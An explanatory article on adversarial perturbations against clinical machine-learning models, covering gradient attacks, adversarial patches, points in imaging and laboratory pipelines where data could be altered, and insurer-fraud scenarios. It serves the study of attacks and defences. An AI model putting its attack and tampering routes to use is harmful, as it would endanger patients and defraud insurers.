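# Imperceptible adversarial changes to clinical data and whether they can be exploited in hospitals

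## Adversarial perturbations and the data hospitals hold

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a chest X-ray or a row of blood results. In the best-known cases, the change to a picture is too faint for a person to see, yet the model misclassifies the picture with high confidence. Spammers did something similar by hand in the early 2000s, when they added innocent words to messages to get them past filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) terminology for the field, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and an effective method against neural networks to 2013.

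Hospitals hold scans, heart tracings, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and written notes, and they run models on many of these. A wrong output could lead to a missed tumour or a payment that wasn't owed. Even if a perturbation fools a model in an experiment, whether anyone could exploit it in a hospital depends on who can change the data, who looks at it, and how people use the model's output.

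### How a small change flips an answer

An X-ray reaches a model as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A blood panel is a much shorter list. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes two phases, training and inference. In training, software uses many images and their correct labels to fit a function from image to label. In inference, the finished function runs on new images. Most yes-or-no classifiers produce a continuous score, and their owners pick a cutoff above which the output is "disease" and below which it is "no disease", so an attacker only has to push the score across the cutoff to change the output.

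The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A hypothetical one reads 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a total above zero means "disease". One patient's scan totals −1.5, so the classifier outputs "no disease".

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, a hundredth of the way from black to white. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the total, but ten thousand of them add 2. The total moves from −1.5 to +0.5, and the output becomes "disease".

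Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel is brightened or darkened by 0.01 with equal probability, about half the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of pixels and is typically about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, which leaves the total near −1.48 or −1.52. The net change would have to be 75 standard deviations from its average to bring the total to zero.

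Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stated the argument in general form. If a linear model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the weighted sum increases it by ε × *m* × *n*. No single input changes by more than ε, however large *n* is, so an attacker can add up many harmless-looking changes across a large image. The argument has much less force for a panel of twenty blood results, which has only twenty terms. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness scale, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. Against a large photograph-recognition network, the attack needed a change of only 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary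 8-bit image file can record.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the toy example explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for tiny changes to add up in the same way, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called that explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested its central assumption. If the explanation held, an image and its perturbed version should fall in the same region of exactly linear behaviour. They did not, and the network was more non-linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The toy example therefore shows how tiny changes can add up but does not fully explain why deep networks fail, although the attacks built on it still work.

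### The two standard attacks

A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker uses the gradient in its place. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label and θ the model's trained parameters. *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by exactly ε, the step size, in the direction that increases the loss. On a linear classifier this is the pixel-by-pixel procedure above.

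One big step can overshoot on a curved surface. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones and checks the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With the gradient taken afresh at each step, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

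*x*ᵗ is the input after *t* steps, and α is the size of each step. *S* is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that move no value by more than ε. The projection Π moves any result outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed point. A single step of size ε from the original input is equivalent to the fast gradient sign method.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Later studies therefore treat the method as a fair measure of a model's weakness. How a change looks to a person and whether it makes medical sense depend entirely on the choice of *S*, the set of allowed changes.

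### What the attacker knows

Both formulas use the gradient, which can be computed exactly only with the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters, the architecture and the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. With enough outputs, the attacker can estimate which direction to change the input, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

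In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target model's gradient trains a substitute model, uses the substitute's gradient to make the perturbation, and sends the perturbed input to the target. This often works, though less well than a direct attack. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, digits perturbed to fool one network caused a 40.9% error rate on another. Examples aimed directly at the second type of network caused an 89.4% error rate.

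Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, used transfer attacks against models for skin, eye and chest images. They called the attacks black-box, but their substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which would be closer to grey-box under NIST's definitions. They reasonably argued that an attacker could guess the architecture because most successful medical image models start from one of a handful of public networks.

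### Poisoning, forgery and plain error

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the finished model then misbehaves, sometimes on records that nobody has touched since. The distinction matters in a hospital because different people have the access each attack needs. An evasion attacker must be able to alter a patient's current scan, whereas a developer may have collected the training data years earlier and in another country.

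A forged finding is a visible medical feature, such as a tumour, that someone adds to an image or removes from it. It can deceive a radiologist even in a hospital that uses no AI. An adversarial perturbation changes the model's output but leaves a real tumour visible to the radiologist.

Ordinary mistakes are also common. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review, reports that 61.9 to 68.2% of laboratory errors happen before the analysis starts, such as when blood is taken from the wrong patient or a tube is contaminated. In the incident reports analysed in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, the share was 77.1%, and human factors caused more than half of all the errors. Such mistakes can harm patients. *When Numbers Lie* describes a patient whose falsely low haemoglobin result led to unnecessary interventions. An error of that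 kind may be far larger than any adversarial perturbation, and it misleads both doctor and model, but it isn't designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. Ordinary errors do give an attacker some cover, since a clinician who notices an odd value can attribute it to a mistake.

### The path of a scan

In *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020) built a laboratory copy of a hospital imaging network for NIST and described how imaging studies are carried out. Staff register the patient, a clinician orders the scan, and someone schedules it. A technologist runs the scanner, checks the images and sends them to the PACS, which stores and distributes medical images. A radiologist opens them at a workstation, interprets them and sends back notes. Registration and order messages use a format called HL7, and images use DICOM, a standard for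 both the files and the network. A DICOM file contains the image and a header with details such as the patient's identity and the type of study.

The model joins this path at different points in different systems. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, scanners send studies to the PACS, which passes them to an AI server in the cloud. The server returns marked-up images for the radiologist to check, and its results go into the written report. In *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*, a router receives each scan from the scanner and can send it separately to the PACS and the AI service.

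An attacker could alter an image at the scanner, on the network, in the archive, or on the link that leads only to the model. If the change is made before the image is sent separately to the radiologist and the model, both receive the altered version, and the radiologist has a chance to notice it. A change on the model's own link hardly needs to be invisible, because the radiologist may never see it except in any marked-up images that come back. An attacker who can alter the model's results on their way back doesn't need a perturbation, because they can change the results directly.

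Cawthra and colleagues rated data alteration, in storage or in transit, as moderately likely for a system without protections, and misuse of legitimate credentials as highly likely. These ratings are judgements about a laboratory set-up, not counts of incidents. DICOM has offered digital signatures, which reveal later changes to a file, since 2001, but most imaging devices do not support them, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020).

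Routing software may use the tags in a scan's header to choose which algorithm runs, as the hospital system in *State of the AI* does. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that headers may be incomplete and that study names vary widely. A scan can therefore fail to reach the right algorithm even without an attack.

### The path of a blood test

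A blood test starts with an order and a sample drawn into a labelled tube. An analyser measures the sample, and the results usually pass through middleware, which *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* describes as software between the instruments and the laboratory's information system. Automatic rules then determine whether a result can be released or must be held for a person to review.

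*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes one Chinese hospital's 359 rules for 60 tests, which illustrate the checks an altered result would face. Most concern the instrument's measuring range and alarms. Sixty check each value against fixed limits, and another 60 are delta checks, which compare it with the patient's previous result. Only four check whether related results make sense together. A report that breaks any rule is held until a person reviews it. At the hospital in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a clotting result that passed every check went into the patient's record without manual review.

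Such rules exist to catch blunders, so a modest shift that stays within limits and close to the last value could pass them. A change made in the electronic health record (EHR) after release would bypass them, and a model that predicts kidney failure, for example, would normally get the number from the EHR. The doctor then usually reads the same altered number as the model, unlike a radiologist who has a separate copy of a scan.

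Both paths can end at an insurer. The hospital turns the patient's diagnoses and treatments into billing codes, and Finlayson and colleagues explain that insurers often demand a particular test as proof before they pay. The hospital or doctor prepares that evidence, so the person with a motive to alter the data may already hold it lawfully.

### When an attack is practically exploitable

Call an attack practically exploitable if it meets five conditions together:

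1. The change goes unnoticed, both by the people who handle the data and by the software that checks it.
2. The attacker can reach the data, at a point before the model reads it and early enough to matter.
3. The change fools the model in use. That means the installed product, with whatever resizing or compression comes before it. Success against a stand-in that researchers trained themselves is only indirect evidence.
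4. The wrong output changes care or payment. If a radiologist overrules it, the attack has failed.
5. The attacker gains more than by simpler means.

Attackers in other fields have tended to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures instead of computing gradients. In a hospital, the equivalent might be to submit another patient's genuine scan. Finlayson and colleagues point out that software could catch such a swap, because medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, whereas a perturbed scan still matches its patient. Perturbation therefore has this advantage over a swap only where someone runs the check.

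## What "imperceptible" can mean

Most experiments with adversarial perturbations require that a person cannot tell the altered input from the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that this is only one of several rules an attacker might face. They defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. They sorted attackers by whether the attacker must start from an input they did not choose, and by what the finished input must look like or contain. The clinical examples below are hypothetical.

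| Category | Starting point | What must hold | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A human cannot detect any change | An intruder alters a chest X-ray so slightly that a radiologist switching between the two versions sees no difference |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | Any change, as long as the content survives | The intruder visibly crops and brightens the X-ray, which still clearly shows the same patient's collapsed lung |
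| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A human would take it for a real input | A clinic invents a believable set of blood results |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a particular content or payload | A clinic writes a claim that must include the code for the operation it wants paid, and may otherwise say anything |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Someone sends meaningless noise to a model whose inputs nobody reviews |

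Gilmer and colleagues preferred "indistinguishable" because it stresses the comparison with the original input. An indistinguishable change always preserves the input's content, but as changes become more visible, they eventually start to damage it. The researchers found no compelling real attack that required the change to be indistinguishable, although a less visible change would often help the attacker.

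Forging a finding in a medical record changes the record's content, but the record can still look real. For example, a scan of a healthy lung with a tumour painted into it can pass for genuine, so it counts as a non-suspicious input.

Radiologists met a similar distinction when hospitals began compressing images to save storage. *Determining optimal medical image compression* reports two limits. At JPEG ratios of roughly 15:1 or less, experts could not reliably tell the compressed image from the original. Stronger compression could be visible and still do no clinical harm. Many researchers favour the stricter limit. They reason, according to *Development of an algorithm to automatically compress a CT image*, that artefacts should not affect the diagnosis if the two images look the same. This assumes that the person who cannot see the difference also makes the diagnosis. The reasoning fails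 when a model makes it, because the model works from pixel values and can respond to differences no reader sees.

### Who is looking, and what they can compare

The strictest test of whether a change is imperceptible is to compare the altered version with the original side by side. Destounis, Somerville and colleagues (2010), in *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, ran such a test with compressed images. Fifteen radiologists viewed the same 100 mammograms in pairs, with the compression levels randomly assigned to the monitors, and could not reliably pick out the less compressed image. Changes to numbers are easy to spot in the same kind of comparison. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, applied the same attack to a photograph of a koala and to a diabetes record. The photograph looked unchanged,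 but anyone could see that the altered row of the table differed from the original, which is one reason they proposed seven properties for judging changes to tables.

A clinician or claims reviewer usually sees only the record in front of them, where a false potassium result of 4.6 looks exactly like a true one. A change that would be easy to spot beside the original is almost impossible to spot without it, provided the new number is believable and fits the values around it.

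A doctor who knows the patient can also compare the record with earlier results, the examination and the patient's appearance. A normal haemoglobin result is unremarkable by itself, but it looks odd to a doctor who saw the patient bleeding heavily that morning. Knowing the patient does little to help a doctor notice faint noise in a scan.

Software can detect changes that no person could see. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggested storing a hash, a short code computed from the data, when the data is captured. If anyone later alters one pixel by one step, the new file's hash will almost certainly differ. But the check will not detect deception that took place before the photograph was taken.

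People never see some of the data that models read. Even a large change to a field that no screen displays can go unnoticed unless software detects it.

Observers may also be on the attacker's side, and the attacker only has to hide a change from people who would object to it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people watching a pirated boxing match, who happily accept strange cropping that gets the stream past a copyright filter. A clinic's billing staff might see an alteration and say nothing.

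Whether people perceive a change also depends on how long and how carefully they look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In some trials the photograph showed no cat. Each colour value changed by at most 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, depending on the trial. People chose the version pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. So a change that a viewer would dismiss as noise can still sway a forced choice. These were everyday photographs, whereas Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested human readers on medical images.

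### Four hard cases

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole, suspects that an insurer's model will classify it as benign, and photographs it again from another angle. The second picture is an unaltered photograph of the same mole, so a hash taken at capture would match. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note that rotating an image to a specific angle can fool a modern network. They suggest that the practice could be an "ethical gray zone", since a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle. The new photograph preserves the content and looks real, but anyone who saw both pictures could easily tell them apart. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, thought many clinicians would be comfortable rotating or scaling an image, or picking the most favourable of several, but would hesitate to submit another patient's picture.

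Leaving a true diagnosis code out of a claim is harder to classify. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. The remaining codes are all true, so a reviewer who sees only the claim cannot notice the gap. A doctor who knows the patient would notice it but might well approve. Whether the omission preserves the claim's content depends on how complete a claim has to be, and hardly at all on perception. The content is intact if the claim only has to list conditions that the patient really has, but not if it is meant to describe the patient fully.

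The third case is a laboratory value changed by less than the laboratory's own error. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and doctors diagnose acute kidney injury when it rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. It also varies for harmless reasons. *24-hour Serum Creatinine Variation Associates with Short- and Long-Term All-Cause Mortality* cites research in which the maximum average change within a day was almost 30% in healthy people. If a patient's creatinine was 1.00 yesterday and is 1.28 today, an attacker who changes 1.28 to 1.31 pushes the rise past the diagnostic threshold. Anyone who sees both numbers can spot the change, but nobody can detect it from 1.31 alone. If the laboratory's repeat measurements typically differ by 0.05, a genuine repeat test might have given the same result.

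Yet the rise is now 0.31 instead of 0.28, and the patient meets the definition of kidney injury. A model that outputs "kidney injury" has applied the rule correctly to a false number, so it is not clear that it has been fooled in the usual sense. The hospital cannot ignore such small changes either. *International Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury* accepts that they may be laboratory or biological variation but defends counting them because they are strongly associated with later death and chronic kidney disease. Random error moves results in both directions, while an attacker who wants more diagnoses always raises them. Across hundreds of patients, software might therefore detect an excess of results just above the threshold, even though no single result looks wrong.

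The last case is a borderline scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks. An attacker who perturbs only images whose true diagnosis is hard to establish can therefore make tampering very difficult to detect, even for experts. They add that deep learning is likely to be most valuable in these same cases. Laboratory tests of attacks avoid this difficulty by using images with agreed labels. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019) observes that, in practice, an individual case often has no "true" value.

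If five out of ten experts call a mole malignant, neither "benign" nor "malignant" is clearly a wrong output from a model. An investigator who had the unaltered image could check whether the model answers differently on it. Without that image, the evidence has to come from many cases together. For example, if an unaltered model would call half of a clinic's borderline moles malignant, but the clinic's model labels 95 in every 100 malignant, that would be suspicious even though an expert could defend each result.

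### The argument from small distance

Researchers usually replace the human observer with a measurement. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the altered one, the common family of distances is

$$\|x' - x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As *p* grows, it approaches the largest change to any single value, which the standard attacks limit with the perturbation budget ε. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such distances on pixels. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances matched human perception.

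Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The altered input lies within distance ε of the original.
2. People do not notice changes smaller than ε.
3. A change that people do not notice leaves the correct answer as it was.
4. The model's answer changes, so the model is now wrong and nobody can see why.

Many researchers also assume the converse of the second step, that people would notice any change larger than ε. This is why they limit the attacker to that budget.

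Anyone who has both files can calculate the distance between them, but finding out what people notice takes an experiment. Sen and colleagues showed online participants pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and asked them to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. After attention checks, 42 of 68 participants remained. In one comparison, the researchers changed 288 colour values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or placed on the cat's eyes. Equal steps give equal distances for every value of *p*, so if distance determined what people notice, participants would have noticed both changes at the same step. Instead, they noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 steps and the change to the eyes at 37. On the macaw, they noticed adversarial noise at about a quarter of the straight-line distance at which they noticed a change spread evenly over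 the whole picture.

The experiment used three photographs and no radiologists, and participants could always go back to the original. Even so, it is strong evidence against the idea that a single cutoff separates noticed from unnoticed changes regardless of where in the image they fall. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim, which Gilmer and colleagues accept, that some budgets are so small that every change within them is invisible.

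An imperceptible change can also be large when measured pixel by pixel. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the maximum amount, but the pattern looks the same. The effect is less extreme in real scans, but *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations of ordinary images. An attacker who moves a picture slightly can far exceed any normal limit on pixel changes and may still escape notice.

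A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned handwritten digits into other digits while staying within distance limits that researchers commonly used. In one example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, changes they made by hand led people to read a different digit 88% of the time. They then tested these digits on a model with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any change within that limit. The model's answers matched people's on only 12% of the digits, because its answers stayed the same when the digits had changed.

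Those changes were visible, so they do not refute the third premise, that an unnoticed change does not alter the correct answer. In medicine, whether that premise holds depends on whether "correct" refers to the patient or to the file. Editing a scan does not change the patient's lungs, so the truth about the patient stays the same even after a crude forgery. But an edit can change the correct reading of the file, as the 0.03 shift in creatinine did.

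A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect one is, in general, as hard as solving the classification task itself, which here is diagnosis. A perfect measure would always place two images with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels, so anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

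Some measures of perceptual similarity are learned from data, though they are imperfect. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that one of them, LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network, correlated well with how visible people found a perturbation. But Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an attacker may be able to fool the classifier and the network that measures similarity at the same time.

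### Why a distance limit is still a useful test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that distance limits are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defend them for their precision. A developer who says that no change within ε will alter the output makes a claim that others can test and refute. The same claim about any change "that a doctor would overlook" is much harder to test. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails under a distance limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Mangal and colleagues go further and treat robustness within the limit as a minimum requirement for safe use in security-critical settings. A developer can sometimes prove that a model meets this requirement for a given input, and the proof then covers every attack within the limit, including attacks that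 nobody has invented yet.

This is a good defence of the test, but passing it is less informative than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues took the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the changes. People could still read the digits easily, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random also made the model misclassify it, typically after about six attempts.

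Failing the test is weak evidence against a model if the budget allows changes large enough to alter the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the test assumes an attacker who controls every input value. Someone who can edit only one laboratory result, or choose among a few billing codes, has much less freedom, so a model could fail the test badly and still be hard for that person to fool.

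### What each attacker needs

An intruder who alters a scan on its way to both the radiologist and the model cannot choose the scan. The radiologist normally has no unaltered copy for comparison, so the change can be faintly visible if it looks like ordinary image noise and does not alter the findings. If the intruder alters only the copy sent to the model, much cruder changes will work.

If someone edits results in the electronic health record, the person who sees the false number will probably be a doctor who knows the patient. The number has to be believable for that patient on that day, which is a stricter standard than being believable for patients in general. How far it is from the true value matters only if somebody still has the true value, for example in the laboratory's own system.

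A clinic that prepares its own evidence for an insurer has the easiest task, because it controls the original record. It can photograph the mole again, choose the most favourable of several pictures or leave out a code, and the insurer never sees the discarded versions. The clinic only needs a record that doesn't look suspicious and includes the code for the service it wants paid. Faint, calculated noise is useful mainly when the attacker has to use one particular image. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe such a case, in which a regulator requires matched images of each trial patient before and after treatment, and a company adds noise to the later images so that an algorithm measures the improvement the company wants.

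## Small changes to medical images and heart tracings

Finlayson and colleagues trained three image classifiers on public collections of images and then attacked them. One was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. Each was adapted from ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers added faint noise to the images, which they computed by projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02. They also tried patches, which are small, visible patterns that cover part of the image. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

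| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The attacked models did worse than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time, because the attacker used the correct label to push each image towards the opposite answer. The models' confidence in their wrong answers averaged 100% in the white-box attacks with noise and at least 90.9% in the black-box ones. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught few of these errors.

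The mole classifier was the most resistant to the black-box noise, which the researchers transferred from another model, but it still misclassified more than 60% of the images. Finlayson and colleagues add that medical images suit an attacker because staff take them in standard positions and at standard exposures. Noise in an X-ray file doesn't have to work under changing light and angles, as noise meant to fool a self-driving car does.

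The evidence that nobody would notice the noise is much weaker. The paper states only that "qualitatively, all attacks were human-imperceptible", which means that the researchers looked at the images themselves and did not test any other readers. The paper also does not state what scale the budget of 0.02 refers to. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to about 5 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. If they ran from −1 to 1, as in some software, the limit would be about 2.5 levels.

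It is hard to judge whether noise is visible from the limit on how much each pixel can change, unless the scale of the pixel values is also known. *RobMedNAS*, a study of networks that turn MRI scans into artificial CT images, describes noise with a limit of 0.15 as too subtle for human eyes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit would be about 38 grey levels in an 8-bit image, which would be hard to miss on an evenly grey area.

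### Patches that anyone can see

An attacker has to calculate faint noise for one particular image, and so needs that image in digital form, but a patch works on images the attacker has never seen. Finlayson and colleagues optimised a single patch over the whole training set while randomly varying its position, rotation and size. The resulting patch pushed the model towards the chosen answer on almost any image.

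A patch could also succeed by hiding the disease. To check this, the researchers made ordinary patches from the real images that each model most confidently assigned to the target class. These patches lowered accuracy on moles from 87.6% to 67.5% but hardly affected accuracy on chest X-rays. Covering part of the image therefore explains part of the mole classifier's drop in accuracy, but not a drop to zero.

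Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes such a patch to the camera lens so that an outside company's software reports disease in every patient. A hash made at capture would not reveal the tampering. In their experiment, they pasted patches into image files and did not test one on a lens. Anyone who opened one of the images would see a strange object in it, so a patch is a threat mainly where nobody looks at the images or where only people involved in the fraud do.

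### A change of one grey level

The most striking figures for tiny changes come from cancer imaging. In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained separate networks to recognise malignant lung nodules on CT, malignant breast lesions on mammograms, and tumours that had spread to the brain on MRI. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a range that an ordinary 8-bit image divides into 255 steps of about 0.0039, so a budget of 0.004 (the most any pixel may change) is almost exactly one grey level. The table shows accuracy under attack by projected gradient descent.

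| Budget | Grey levels | CT | Mammography | MRI | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 60.0% |

The strongest attacks probably changed the model's answer on almost every CT scan, even though accuracy levels off at about 25%. The MRI model got 6.36% of the unaltered scans wrong, and under the strongest attacks it got exactly 6.36% right. On the other two kinds of scan, the lowest accuracy is also equal or close to the original error rate. This would happen if the attack software pushed each image away from the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Because there are only two possible answers, nearly all the right answers would become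 wrong and nearly all the wrong ones would become right.

A follow-up study fits the same explanation. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) started with an MRI model that was 92.4% accurate. The attack at 0.004 reduced its accuracy to 7.65%, again almost exactly its original error rate. The 25.6% on CT therefore mainly reflects how often the CT model was wrong before the attack, and does not mean that it was more robust than the models whose accuracy Finlayson and colleagues reduced to zero.

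Joel and colleagues conclude that models for medical images are more vulnerable than models for other pictures. They suggest this is because medical images are so uniform that a small change stands out to the network, or because the networks are too large for the task. Image size could also explain the difference. The CT and MRI images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the everyday photographs 32 by 32, so the attacker had 49 times as many pixels to change. In the simple linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, if the change to each pixel is limited to a fixed amount, the possible effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The experiment included no photographs of the same size as the medical images, so it cannot separate the effect of medical content from the effect of image size.

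A budget of only 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, already reduces accuracy on CT to 41.8%. But an 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the image would round most of the change away. The change would survive only if the attacker could pass numbers directly to the model, or if the file stored finer steps, as CT files usually do.

The fifth of CT images that were easiest to flip all changed class at a budget below 0.0003. When Joel and colleagues set these images aside, the model's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 75.4% to 81.3%. The scans that are easiest to flip are therefore often ones that the model gets wrong even without an attack. They suggest sending such scans to a radiologist.

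### How display settings change what a radiologist sees

Joel and colleagues did not test whether readers could see a change of one grey level. On a CT scan, that depends partly on how the image is displayed. A scanner records the density of each point in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. This range is too wide to show clearly in 256 greys, so the radiologist picks a window, a band of values to spread across those greys. Anything below the window looks black and anything above it looks white.

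Radiopaedia's *windowing ct*, a page from an online radiology reference, gives a typical width of 1,500 units for the lungs and 350 to 400 for soft tissue. With 256 greys, each grey level covers about 5.9 units in the lung window and about 1.6 in a soft-tissue window 400 units wide. Debian's *ImageDisplay.md*, a guide to displaying DICOM images, gives the conversion for values inside the window:

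$$g = \Big(\frac{v - c}{w} + 0.5\Big) \times 255$$

Here *v* is the value in Hounsfield units, *w* is the window width minus 1, *c* is the centre of the window minus 0.5, and *g* is the grey level before rounding. Suppose an attacker raises one point from 41 to 44 units:

- In a lung window 1,500 wide and centred on −600, the grey level moves from 236.63 to 237.14. Both round to 237, so the change disappears from the screen.
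- In a soft-tissue window 400 wide and centred on 40, it moves from 128.46 to 130.38. After rounding, the point goes from 128 to 130.

Other starting values give slightly different results. In the lung window, the same 3-unit change would raise about half of all points by one level and leave the rest unchanged. A much narrower window would make the change far more visible. One setting that Radiopaedia lists for suspected stroke is only 8 units wide, so the change would cover more than a third of the range from black to white, although this setting also magnifies the scanner's ordinary noise.

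Large changes can also be invisible. If an attacker raises the value of a piece of bone from 400 to 700 Hounsfield units, it stays pure white in both the lung and soft-tissue windows.

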